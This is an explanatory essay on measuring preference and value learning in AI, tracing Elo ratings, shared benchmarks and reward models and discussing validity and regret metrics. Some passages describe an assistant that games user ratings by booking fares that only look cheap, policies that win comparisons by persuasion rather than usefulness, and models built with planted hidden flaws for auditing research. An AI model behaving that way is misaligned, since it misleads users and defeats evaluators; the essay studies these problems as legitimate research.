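# How to measure how well AI systems learn human preferences

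## How ratings and shared benchmarks made progress in games visible

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings, demonstrations or corrections. AI developers rely on it because nobody can write a complete rule in advance for what makes an answer helpful or a robot's behaviour acceptable. But people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and a system can learn from many such judgments. Researchers call it value learning when the aim is to learn the goals or values behind the choices, and not only to predict the next choice.

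Measuring preference learning means finding out how well a system has learned what people want, and whether this year's version is better at it than last year's. Researchers who worked on game-playing programs had an easier form of this question, and they answered it well. From the 1980s on, anyone could look up the best chess program's strength on a scale with a definite meaning and see how much it had gained in a year. Preference learning has since borrowed the formula behind that scale.

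### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system that carries his name. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970. Each player has one number. From the numbers of two players, R_A and R_B, the formula gives the score that player A should expect, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0:

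E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings. With equal ratings, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 0.5. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The formula doesn't predict how many games will be drawn. An expected score of 0.76 fits both 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games and 52 wins and 48 draws.

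After each game or tournament, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that sets how much a single result counts. For example, a player rated 1613 enters a five-round tournament, loses to a player rated 1609, draws with one rated 1477, beats two rated 1388 and 1586, and loses to one rated 1720. The actual score is 2.5. The formula gives expected scores of 0.51, 0.69, 0.79, 0.54 and 0.35 for the five games, for a total of 2.88. With K = 32, the change is 32 × (2.5 − 2.88), or about −12, and the new rating is 1601. The rating fell despite an equal number of wins and losses because the opponents' average rating was only 1556.

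An overrated player keeps scoring below expectation and losing points until the predictions match the results. An Elo rating therefore predicts future results as well as summarizing past ones, and anyone can check those predictions by playing more games.

### Four decades of chess programs

The Swedish Chess Computer Association applied the same arithmetic to software. It played chess programs against one another, thousands of games in all, and published a rating list from 1984 until the end of 2023. The leader in 1984 stood at 1631 points and the leader in 2018 at 3502, a gain of about 55 points a year. Nobody had to play the 1984 program against the 2018 one to find this out, since a chain of intermediate programs connects them. (The formula would give the older program about one point in 48,000 games. Weaker players do better in practice than Elo's model predicts, so the figure is not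 to be taken literally.)

Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) used several such lists and older estimates to put the improvement of chess programs at around fifty points a year over four decades. The data were consistent with faster hardware accounting for about half of it, though she called those estimates very noisy. A later study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, looked for sudden jumps in the Swedish list. It found no jump equal to ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018, meaning that no new leader had a rating the earlier trend would have reached only ten years later.

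Ratings showed yearly progress in computer chess that headlines could not. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the press treated the match as a turning point. The top rating on the Swedish list, which covered programs on ordinary computers, rose by 81 points that year and by 42 the next.

### The jump of 2008

The top rating rose unusually fast in 2008, partly because the Swedish testers changed their computers that year. The leader at the end of 2007, Rybka 2.3.1, had 2935 points, and the leader at the end of 2008, Deep Rybka 3, had 3238, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of four years' progress. The new machines had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. Someone who saw only the list would have credited the hardware's contribution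 to better software.

Grace could work out how much of the 303-point jump was a measuring artefact because two other groups were rating the same programs and had not changed their hardware. Their lists also jumped when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead, so some of the gain was real. The Swedish jump was about 120 points larger than theirs, which matches what the new computers had added on average. That leaves about 180 points attributable to the program.

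The other lists also had faults. On one, the ratings of all the top programs fell by around 200 points at the start of 2012. The programs cannot have become weaker, because the 2011 software was still available, and Grace attributed the drop to a change of method. These errors don't make the ratings useless, but catching them took several independent measurements of the same programs and a record of the conditions under which each group made them.

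She also worried that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measure to guide their work, so progress on a well-defined metric will tend to overstate the progress people care about. This concern applies to all measurement of preferences.

### One task, public data, one metric, a leaderboard

Chess programs can be compared by having them play each other, but programs that read handwriting can't, and for a long time each laboratory tested its program on its own samples. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces the use of shared samples to Bell Labs around 1960, where two researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Highleyman then offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and postage. Another pair of researchers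 had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but it recognised only 19.6% of those on the shared cards. One of that pair later trained his method on the characters of 40 of the writers and tested it on those of the other ten, probably the first documented case of keeping training data and test data apart.

The practice became policy in 1986, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, returned to AI after a decade of distrust. DARPA project manager Charles Wayne introduced the common task framework, which required a detailed definition of the task and an explicit numerical measure of success. A neutral body, the US standards institute NIST, prepared the test data and ran the evaluations. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, but they were soon scoring their own systems every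 hour. Some laboratories joined the evaluations without DARPA money.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide a modern benchmark into four components: a learning problem that defines what the system must predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a well-known example, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the metric is the share of correct answers. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes good methods from better ones.

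All of this depends on ground truth, an answer that people accept as correct independently of the system under test. In MNIST, for example, someone wrote a 7, and the label "7" existed before any program processed the image. When there is ground truth, a score on the evaluation set is a sound estimate of the average error on new items, provided that the developers have kept the evaluation items out of training, that the items are independent draws from one source, and that there are enough of them. Whether a good score on MNIST means that a system can read handwriting is a separate question of construct validity.

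### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a shared benchmark of this kind for video games. The free software lets a learning program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image, chooses one of 18 joystick actions, and gets the change in the game's score as its reward. The researchers chose these games partly because other people had made them. A researcher who designs both the method and the test can easily make a test that suits the method without meaning to.

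The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console, so it can simulate five minutes of play in as little as three seconds. The team tuned their methods on five games and then tested them on fifty others. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five games but far worse on the rest, so results from the five alone would have made it look decent.

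A difficulty remained. A good score in Breakout is a few hundred points and a good score in Ms. Pac-Man is many thousands, so the raw scores cannot go into one average. The solution that caught on places each score between that of a random player and that of a person. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, write it as:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

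On this scale, random play scores 0% and the human reference 100%. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned from the screen alone, scored 401.2 in Breakout, where random play gets 1.7 and the human reference 31.8. It beat random play by 399.5 points, compared with the human's 30.1, which gives 1,327%. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 2,311, compared with 307.3 for random play and 15,693.4 for the human, which gives 13%.

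Bellemare and colleagues had been wary of comparing programs with people, because human players often do not try to maximise the score and they bring knowledge of the world that a program lacks. Researchers used human scores as a reference anyway. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still takes its random and human scores from the original DQN study as fixed references, but papers citing that study do not always list the same values. The 2026 paper gives a human score of 6,951.6 for Ms. Pac-Man, while van Hasselt and colleagues, who credit the same study, give 15,693.4. Using the lower figure raises the same DQN result from 13% to 30%.

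The human reference score is also modest. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) puts the median human world record at about 4,400% on the same scale, compared with about 200% for Rainbow, a successor to DQN. An agent with twice the reference score may therefore be far behind the best humans, and the paper calls claims of superhuman play on this basis misleading.

Averages across games hide failures as well. DQN's mean score over 49 games was 241% and its median 93.5%, because a few very high scores, like the one in Breakout, pull up the mean. By 2020 the strongest programs beat the human reference on 51 or 52 of 57 games, often by a factor of ten, but often learned nothing in the rest. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, therefore counted the games in which an agent passed the reference instead of averaging its scores, and presented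 the first agent to pass it on all 57.

### Rankings travel better than scores

The Atari results also depend on how the tester starts the game. Van Hasselt and colleagues report two protocols. In the first, play begins at the game's opening, after a short random delay, and lasts up to five minutes. In the second, play begins at points taken from a human expert's game, so that an agent cannot rely on a memorised sequence of moves, and lasts up to half an hour. The table gives normalised scores over 49 games for DQN; Double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of its actions; and Gorila, a version of DQN that runs on many machines at once.

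| Agent | Median, game's own start | Median, human starts | Mean, game's own start | Mean, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% | 241.1% | 122.0% |
| Gorila | 96% | 78% | 495% | 259% |
| Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% | 330.3% | 273.1% |

By median score, the three agents rank in the same order under both protocols, although DQN's own figure falls by half. So Double DQN beats DQN under either protocol, but DQN's score of 93.5% of human level depends on the protocol used. By mean score, Gorila and Double DQN swap places between protocols. van Hasselt and colleagues note that Gorila's different infrastructure makes a direct comparison unclear. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that evaluation methods on the platform had grown diverse.

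Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, describes the same pattern on a much larger scale in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. His central example is ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other datasets, and their ranking was largely the same on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

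He is less confident about language models. They train on huge, barely curated collections of web text, so one model may rank above another only because it trained on more material like the test. Training every model on the same task data before the test can correct for this. Language models are also tested on benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Rankings were found to be stable for a particular period and kind of test, and they may not be stable for a new one.

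### What games supplied

Looking back over chess and Atari, it is possible to say fairly exactly what made progress so easy to see:

- The result was beyond dispute. Checkmate is checkmate, and the console keeps the score.
- Repetition was cheap, so testers could play enough games to tell a small improvement from luck.
- There was a common scale, either Elo points or the normalised score.
- There was a human reference point, even if a rough one.
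- There was room above human level. The top of the Swedish list gained more than 1,100 points between 1997 and 2023, because programs that no person could beat could still test each other.

Elo ratings, however, are meaningful only within the pool of players who produced them. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction, so a 2800 rating in one pool cannot be compared with a 2800 rating in another unless some players have competed in both. The Swedish association had to play its programs against humans in 2000 to tie its list to the human scale.

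A single number per player also cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Suppose A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C. The formula then puts A 200 points above B and B 200 above C, so it predicts that A will score 91% against C. If C instead scores 76% against A, no three ratings fit. The best compromise is to rate all three equally and predict 50% for every pairing, which is wrong by 26 percentage points. Groups of people choosing among three options can produce the same kind of cycle.

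### From the result of a game to a person's choice

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, created a shared benchmark for predicting human taste. It offered $1 million for a program that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own did. It published 100 million ratings from 480,189 customers, held back three million for evaluation and put up a leaderboard. According to Orr and Kang, a team reached the target in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the winning system. The extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and by then the company was streaming films and could see what people watched, paused and finished, which it cared about more than their star ratings. The held-back ratings were a perfect answer key for predicting stars, but that was no longer what Netflix most wanted to know.

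Systems that write text have no such answer key, since a request for a poem or for advice has many acceptable answers. Developers usually start by having people look at two outputs for the same request and pick the better one, a judgment called a pairwise comparison. They then use these judgments to fit a reward model, which takes a request and an output and returns a numerical score. Finally, they train a policy, the system that answers users, to produce outputs that get high scores from the reward model.

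The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one option beats the other. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The Bradley–Terry model is Elo's formula in different units. Elo's formula uses powers of 10 and divides the rating difference by 400, while the Bradley–Terry model uses powers of e, so one unit of reward equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A reward lead of 1.15 is therefore equivalent to a lead of about 200 Elo points, and either gives the higher-rated side a 0.76 probability of winning the comparison.

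Training adjusts the model to reduce its total penalty over all comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If A leads by 1.15, the penalty is 0.27 if the person picked A and 1.43 if the person picked B. Each comparison pushes A's score up or down in proportion to the actual outcome (1 if the person picked A, 0 if B) minus the predicted probability of A. This is again Elo's update, actual score minus expected score, with the learning rate in place of K.

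Elo's system stores a number for each player and cannot rate a newcomer, whereas a reward model computes its score from the text and can score an output that nobody has compared with another. Reward models still share the limits of Elo ratings. Adding ten to the score of every possible answer to a request changes no prediction, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Giving each answer a single score also cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the same is true of ratings for three chess players.

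Preference comparisons lack the first thing on the list of what games supplied, which is a result everyone can agree on. The rules of chess determine who won. When a person compares two answers, their choice is treated as the result, but no rule determines whether they chose correctly. They may have read in haste or been won over by a confident tone, and the next person may want something else. A chess program that learns to win more games has become stronger, but a policy's rating can rise either because it has become more useful to people or only because it has become better at getting them to pick its answers.

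## Deciding what to measure and what the measure must do

A tester who wants to know whether an AI system has become more useful to people has to decide what "useful" means. It might mean that the system can predict a person's next choice, infer the goal behind their choices, act on that goal, or do what the person would want on reflection. Researchers easily confuse these four because a good result on one looks like evidence for the rest, but a system can do one without doing the next.

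### One traveller, four targets

Suppose Nadia flies to client meetings most weeks, and an assistant learns from her past bookings that she takes the earliest direct flight. On 50 bookings that the developer held back from training, the assistant predicts her choice 45 times, an accuracy of 90%.

Suppose an AI assistant learns to book a traveler on the 6 a.m. flight, which she takes because her clients meet at noon. When the clients move their meetings to 5 p.m., the assistant keeps booking the 6 a.m. flight. It had learned a habit that served her goal under the old schedule, and no booking made under that schedule could have revealed the mistake. To find out whether an assistant has learned the goal, a tester has to change the circumstances so that following the habit and serving the goal require different flights.

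Another assistant would pass that test. It has inferred that Nadia wants to land about two hours before a meeting without paying much, and it ranks unfamiliar itineraries correctly when asked. But its developer trained it to earn high ratings on the confirmation screen, where baggage fees don't appear, so it books fares that look cheap and cost her more by the time she lands. Only a record of what it books and how the trips turn out would show that it doesn't act on the goal it inferred.

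Suppose an assistant always books the itinerary that best fits Nadia's goal. In December she finds that she spent 90 nights away from home that year, and says she would have held half the meetings by video if she had seen the total in January. The assistant followed her preference at each booking but didn't serve what she wanted on reflection. Testing whether an assistant does that requires her considered judgment, which is much harder to collect than her bookings.

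A system can also meet one target fully and still miss another. If Nadia clicks on the wrong date in one booking out of twenty, a perfect predictor of her clicks will predict those wrong dates, whereas a good assistant will query them. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* argues more broadly that values appear only in descriptions of people at a certain level of abstraction, above biology and below population statistics, and that training for predictive power alone pushes an AI towards the lower levels.

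Some evidence suggests that users also distinguish what an AI system understands from how it acts. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had 607 people rate AI systems in six scenarios. The ratings fell into two groups, one for whether the system seemed to understand what mattered to the user and one for whether its actions reflected it. The same split appeared in a separate sample of 259 people. However, their 13-item questionnaire measures only perceived alignment, so Nadia would have given the assistant high marks on the day it made the booking, when she didn't yet know about the baggage fees.

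### Why choices do not fix the goal

It is tempting to think that with enough of Nadia's choices only one goal would fit. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that no amount of behaviour is enough. They explain behaviour with two parts. A reward function R gives the person's goals as numbers, and a planner p turns goals into behaviour, with all the person's errors and biases included. If π stands for what Nadia would do in every possible situation, an explanation fits when p(R) = π. The following explanations all fit:

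- She wants exactly what she does. R gives 1 to each action she takes and 0 to every other, and the planner is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite. R gives −1 to each action she takes and 0 to every other, and the planner always picks the worst option.
- She wants nothing. R is zero everywhere, and the planner produces her behaviour as a reflex.

Each of these predicts the same booking in every situation, so observing another thousand bookings wouldn't show which is right. But an assistant should put her on the 6 a.m. flight if she is rational and keep her off it if she always picks the worst option. If she wants nothing, it makes no difference. Other goals can also fit her bookings when paired with a suitable planner. *Value learning* lists Armstrong's 2018 post on the subject, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*.

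Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when they have too many, doesn't help here. Suppose the true account of Nadia is a long program that contains her goals and biases and produces her behaviour. Adding a short line that sets her goal as doing whatever the program outputs gives the first explanation on the list. The empty explanations are therefore never much more complicated than the true one, and they may be simpler because they don't have to separate goals from biases.

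The problem remains even if we know how rational the person is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) works out which reward functions cannot be distinguished using various kinds of data, even in unlimited supply. For example, suppose Nadia's flight runs late one time in ten. Under one reward function, arriving on time is worth 10 to her and arriving late is worth 0, so the flight is worth 9 on average. Under another, she doesn't mind delays, and either arrival is worth 9. She prefers the flight to a train worth 7 in both cases, and no choice between this flight and an alternative will show whether she minds delays. If a strike then raises the delay rate to one in two, the flight is worth 5 under the first reward function and still 9 under the second. If the first is correct but an assistant has learned the second, it will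 book the flight when she would prefer the train.

Some ambiguities are harmless because they don't change what the assistant does. An assistant could credit Nadia with 10 points for reaching her client, or with 4 for reaching the connecting airport and 6 for the last leg, as long as it takes the 4 back if she turns round and goes home. In general, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ leaves the best plan unchanged. Φ can be any function of the situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole trip, the added terms cancel except at the start and the end. If Φ is zero at the end, every trip from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount. A measure that compared reward functions number by number would wrongly count such a difference as an error.

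Better data narrows the range. If Nadia compares an on-time arrival with a late one directly, her answer shows whether she minds delays. If she answers without error, comparisons of definite outcomes reveal only how she ranks them. If her errors follow a known formula, how often she gives each answer also reveals how strongly she prefers one outcome to another.

The usual formula, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better options more often, with odds of e^(β × difference in value) between two options, where β sets how consistent they are. The Bradley–Terry model is this assumption with β absorbed into the scores, so every reward model fitted with it relies on a theory of human error. The theory rules out the possibility that Nadia always picks the worst option, which seems reasonable, but it also treats repeated mistakes as preferences. If she regularly takes a £60 fare with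 a £50 baggage fee over an all-inclusive £90 fare because she overlooks the fee, a program that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that she likes the first airline enough to pay £20 more for it.

Researchers can add other assumptions. They can treat what Nadia says about her goals as evidence, trust her slow and well-informed choices more than her hasty ones, or use findings from psychology about common biases. They can also give people a known goal by having them play a game for a score. The first three assumptions come from outside the choices and need evidence of their own.

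### Whether there is a fixed goal to find

All of this assumes that Nadia has a settled goal for the data to reveal. Joel Saarinen, an AI safety researcher, disputes this in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024). He argues that the right value to act on depends on small details of the situation. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it's your sister's bachelorette party. Any values or reward function that someone writes down could therefore give the wrong answer because of a detail they left out. When a commenter pointed out that methods for inferring rewards from behaviour do allow for human error, Saarinen replied that they still assume one ultimate reward function from which people sometimes stray.

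The party example doesn't prove this by itself, because a reward function can take the whole situation as its input, including whose party it is. The example does show that a short list of values is not enough and that a test has to cover many situations.

A stronger case comes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Saarinen reviews. People's values change over their lives, and Pettigrew proposes that they make decisions by weighting the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Saarinen's example is retirement saving. Saving 15% of income has a utility of 10 for the future self, 6 for the present self and 3 for the past self, while saving 10% has utilities of 4, 9 and 7. With equal weights, saving 10% scores higher, at 6.67 to 6.33. If the future self gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, saving 15% scores higher, at 7.25 to 6. Pettigrew suggests considerations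 for choosing the weights, such as the sacrifices a past self made, but no fixed rule.

Nadia's preferences in January and December conflict in the same way. A tester can measure how well an assistant agrees with either set, or with a weighted mixture, but the choice of standard could reverse the ranking of two assistants. The tester therefore has to say which standard the test uses.

### What researchers have meant by values

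Published work on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, rarely states such a standard. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers in the field and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Most papers (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 90% treated values as measurable. In 91%, the researchers did not say which group's values the system should follow. Only 29 papers reported how many people had supplied the judgments.

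These percentages need some care. The reviewers started from four influential papers, one of them titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and selected from the work that cited them, so they were bound to find a lot of research on preferences. Their coders also had trouble agreeing on whether a paper defined values. Two coders gave the same answer 75.1% of the time, but two people who each answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers would agree on 0.79² + 0.21², or 67%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

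κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Smart and colleagues report 0.22 for the question about definitions and 0.47 for the question about preferences and principles. Most papers in the sample probably do leave values undefined, but the 79% figure is rough.

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a separate review of 172 articles, also aimed to define value alignment more precisely. Hegemann and colleagues define values as principles that guide a person across situations, goals as the particular ends a person pursues in a task, and preferences as rankings of the available options in light of both. Nadia prefers the 6 a.m. flight because her goal is to arrive before noon, but her goal for any one booking may not reveal what she values in her work and home life.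 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects on these grounds to treating preferences as the basis of alignment. A test of predicted preferences can still be sound, as long as nobody presents the result as a measurement of values.

### What the measure must do

After choosing a target and a standard, the tester can check whether the measure meets several requirements.

| Requirement | How to check it |
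|---|---|
| Validity: the score reflects the chosen target | Score systems that are known to differ on the target, such as Nadia's assistants, and see whether the order comes out right |
| Reliability: the score doesn't depend on who judged or on which items came up | Repeat the test with new judges and new items, and compare the scores |
| A known ceiling: the tester knows the best score anyone could reach | Have several people judge the same items, and have some of them judge the items twice |
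| Sensitivity: a real improvement moves the score | Weaken a system slightly, for example by training it on half the data, and see whether its score falls |
| Resistance to gaming: a high score is hard to get without the quality | Pay a team to build a bad system that scores well |
| Validity under optimisation: the score still means something after a policy has trained on it | Train a policy to raise the score, then judge its outputs afresh by other means |
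| Fair treatment of disagreement: serving the majority alone doesn't earn full marks | Break the score down by group, and score a system that ignores the minority |
| Comparability over time: this year's score means what last year's did | Test an old, unchanged system again every year |
| Affordable cost: people can run the test as often as they need to | Price one full run at the precision required |

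The comparability check would have caught the sudden drop on one chess rating list in 2012. The validity check comes first because a test that measures the wrong thing can pass every other check.

Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt an account of construct validity from psychological and educational testing, in which validity is a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. They write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M support the inference I only together with the assumptions A. The tester states the inference, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

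Nadia's first assistant predicted 90% of her held-back bookings correctly, and the developer wants to infer from this that it will book well for her. That inference needs at least three assumptions: that her past choices reveal what she wants, that future trips will resemble past ones, and that the assistant acts on what it has learned. The second is false because her meetings have moved to five o'clock. It is still true that the assistant could predict her choices under the old timetable, but that gives her little reason to hand over her bookings.

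Freiesleben and Zezulka also name some ways an assumption can fail. A test of only short business trips lacks content validity for travel in general, because it covers too little of the task. It lacks external validity if the results change on another test of the same task. It lacks consequential validity if an airline or employer that chooses its assistant by the score doesn't end up with better trips.

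Sensitivity depends largely on the number of comparisons. Suppose two reward models have true pairwise accuracies of 70% and 72%, meaning that they give the higher score to the option people chose in that share of comparisons. If each is tested on its own set of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, as large as the improvement itself. With 10,000 comparisons each, the standard error falls to about 0.64 points, and the improvement is about three times as large. But ten times as many judgments cost roughly ten times as much, so a more sensitive measure is less affordable.

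Comparability conflicts with resistance to gaming in much the same way. A test that stays fixed for ten years makes comparison easy, but it gives developers ten years to tune their systems to it. Testers can replace some items each year and score the same older systems on both versions to link the results, just as shared opponents link two pools of chess players.

### Whether to build one at all

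Researchers disagree about whether the field should want such a measure. P., a user of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argued for one in *All of P.'s Comments + Replies*. P. was surprised to find no standard public benchmark for value learning, although the data to make one existed. P. wanted a program to learn from people playing a game, without ever seeing the score. This would show directly when a learned goal broke down under optimisation, and a number to improve might draw mainstream machine-learning researchers to the problem. Someone replied that such tests already existed, on Atari games and simulated robots, and that the field lacked only a single standard. P. agreed that some researchers ran similar tests, but said that those researchers' programs learned from other programs instead of people and that nobody had standardised the details.

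Another respondent had a more basic objection to treating value learning as a priority, which was that they didn't expect an inability to learn human values to be a problem for advanced AI. *Learning values versus learning knowledge* helps explain this view. An AI that deals with people will learn what they mean by "chocolate bar" well enough to know what they are asking for, even though the term is hard to define, but programming an AI to create chocolate bars is a separate problem.

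People have long disputed how much of the difficulty lies in identifying human values and how much lies in getting an AI to care about them. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* grants that people at MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, always expected extra difficulty in getting an AI to care. But its author also remembers them treating identifying valuable outcomes as a serious problem. *I claim that to the extent ordinary humans can do this* replies that values have to be specified well enough to survive strong optimisation, which takes more than giving pleasing answers to ethical dilemmas.

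If the reply to P. is right, a high score for answering questions about values is worth little, and someone still has to measure whether systems act on what they know. P.'s game would test this, because the program's score depends on its moves. But good play wouldn't establish what the program is trying to achieve. Petersen (2020) observes in *Machines learning values* that it is unclear how to determine a system's values from its physical or computational structure. If testers infer its values from behaviour instead, they face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, with the machine in Nadia's place.

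Other critics object to organising research around a metric. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed measuring progress in alignment auditing, the search for hidden flaws in a model, by building models with planted flaws and counting how often AI investigators found them. Marks argued that without such a metric, a field struggles to recruit newcomers and to tell which research is producing results. Richard Ngo replied in the comments that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people, and that junior researchers should try to understand misalignment instead of optimising a proxy that somebody else designed. Ngo added that if physicists after Galileo had organised their work around a number, they would have had no idea which number to choose.

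Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none and asked why this one was bad, which seems the right question. Ngo's history is a good argument against expecting a benchmark to produce the next theory of how values work. It is a weaker argument against measurement by a developer who already trains systems on human judgments and has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one. The developer will use some measure anyway, even if only an impression from reading a few dozen answers.

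*Making progress bars for Alignment*, a hackathon announcement, disagrees with Ngo and holds that flawed targets are better than none. It does include a way to find the flaws, by asking one set of teams to build models that score highly on a safety benchmark without having the values its makers were looking for.

The more practical objections to Marks's proposal came from people who liked parts of it. Fabien Roger expected most auditing methods to find a given planted flaw either almost always or almost never, so he thought a rise from 50% to 60% would matter less than a method that clearly works where others fail. Good test cases also take a lot of work to make. Marks estimated that one model with a planted flaw had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could now make another in 1.5 to 3 months. Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test cases would be quite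 unlike the kinds of misalignment that worry him most, in which case better scores on them wouldn't be much use. The same objection applies to a value-learning benchmark built on video games, because winning at Breakout is a much simpler goal than planning a year of travel.

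## Testing against an objective the system cannot see

Preference data don't include a correct answer to check the learner against, but an experimenter can supply one by choosing the true objective herself. She might use the score in Breakout, which may be a poor stand-in for a person's values but is known exactly. She generates demonstrations or comparisons from the objective, gives the learner only those, and then grades it on the objective it never saw. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the data still don't determine the goal, but she can measure how far off the learner's guess is.

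P. proposed a benchmark of this kind with people as the teachers. The players should be new to the game and try to score as high as they can, but play badly enough that a program that only copied them would also do badly. The program learns from a recording of what they saw and which buttons they pressed, then plays in their place and is scored on the points it earns. P. also described a harder version for two players. One player is a program that imitates a recorded human. The other is the program under test, which has to raise the first player's score without access to recordings or the score.

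P. preferred games to written tasks because a tester can compute a game's score exactly, whereas a language model can write plausible nonsense about the effects of its actions. Another commenter pointed out that two public collections of people playing Atari games could supply the recordings. The commenter guessed that researchers made little use of these collections because the field had moved from demonstrations to comparisons, and from games to language models.

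A game's score is a rather narrow goal. In a forum thread on *databases of human behaviour and preferences*, Charlie Steiner found it a little dull for the score to be a good proxy for human value, and suggested games that involve aesthetic choices. Davidson et al. (2025) show one way to combine richer goals with an exact score. They studied goals people had made up in a simulated physics game, wrote each as a program that computes a score, and proposed an early method for inferring such goals from behaviour.

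### Scoring what the learner earns

The simplest way to grade a learner is to train a policy on whatever it inferred and see how much of the true objective that policy gives up:

normalised regret = (best − learned) / (best − random)

All three terms are scores on the hidden objective. If the best policy earns 1,000 points, random behaviour earns 100 and the learner's policy earns 775, the regret is 225/900, or 0.25. The learner has missed a quarter of the available improvement over random behaviour. A regret of 0 means the learner's policy matches the best policy, 1 means it does no better than random behaviour, and anything above 1 means it does worse.

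Researchers don't all use the same baseline. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, divides the policy's score by the score of a policy trained on the true reward. With the numbers above, the ratio is 0.775 if training on the true reward reaches the full 1,000, and 0.86 if it reaches only 900. The second ratio is higher because it doesn't penalise the learner for the 100 points that the training method misses even with the true reward. A random policy would score about 0.1 on this measure, not zero.

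Both scores require training a policy, which takes a lot of compute and can mislead in two ways, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains. The training may fail even though the learned reward is right, so a good learner scores badly, or the learned reward may be wrong in a way that the test doesn't expose. Suppose a user values destination A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0, and the learner swaps the values of B and C. The policy goes to A, and its regret is 0. If A then closes, the policy goes to C and earns 0, while the best choice earns 5 and a random choice earns 2.5 on average. Its regret is now (5 − 0)/(5 − 2.5), or 2.

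### Why squared error misleads

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the learned reward function with the true one directly, without training a policy. The obvious measure is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the two functions, but it can be lower for a function that reverses the true ranking than for one that preserves it. Suppose the true function R gives three trips 1, 2 and 3 points. The function 2R + 5 gives them 7, 9 and 11, so it ranks them as R does, with a mean squared error of about 50. The function 4 − R reverses the ranking by giving them 3, 2 and 1, and its error is only about 2.7.

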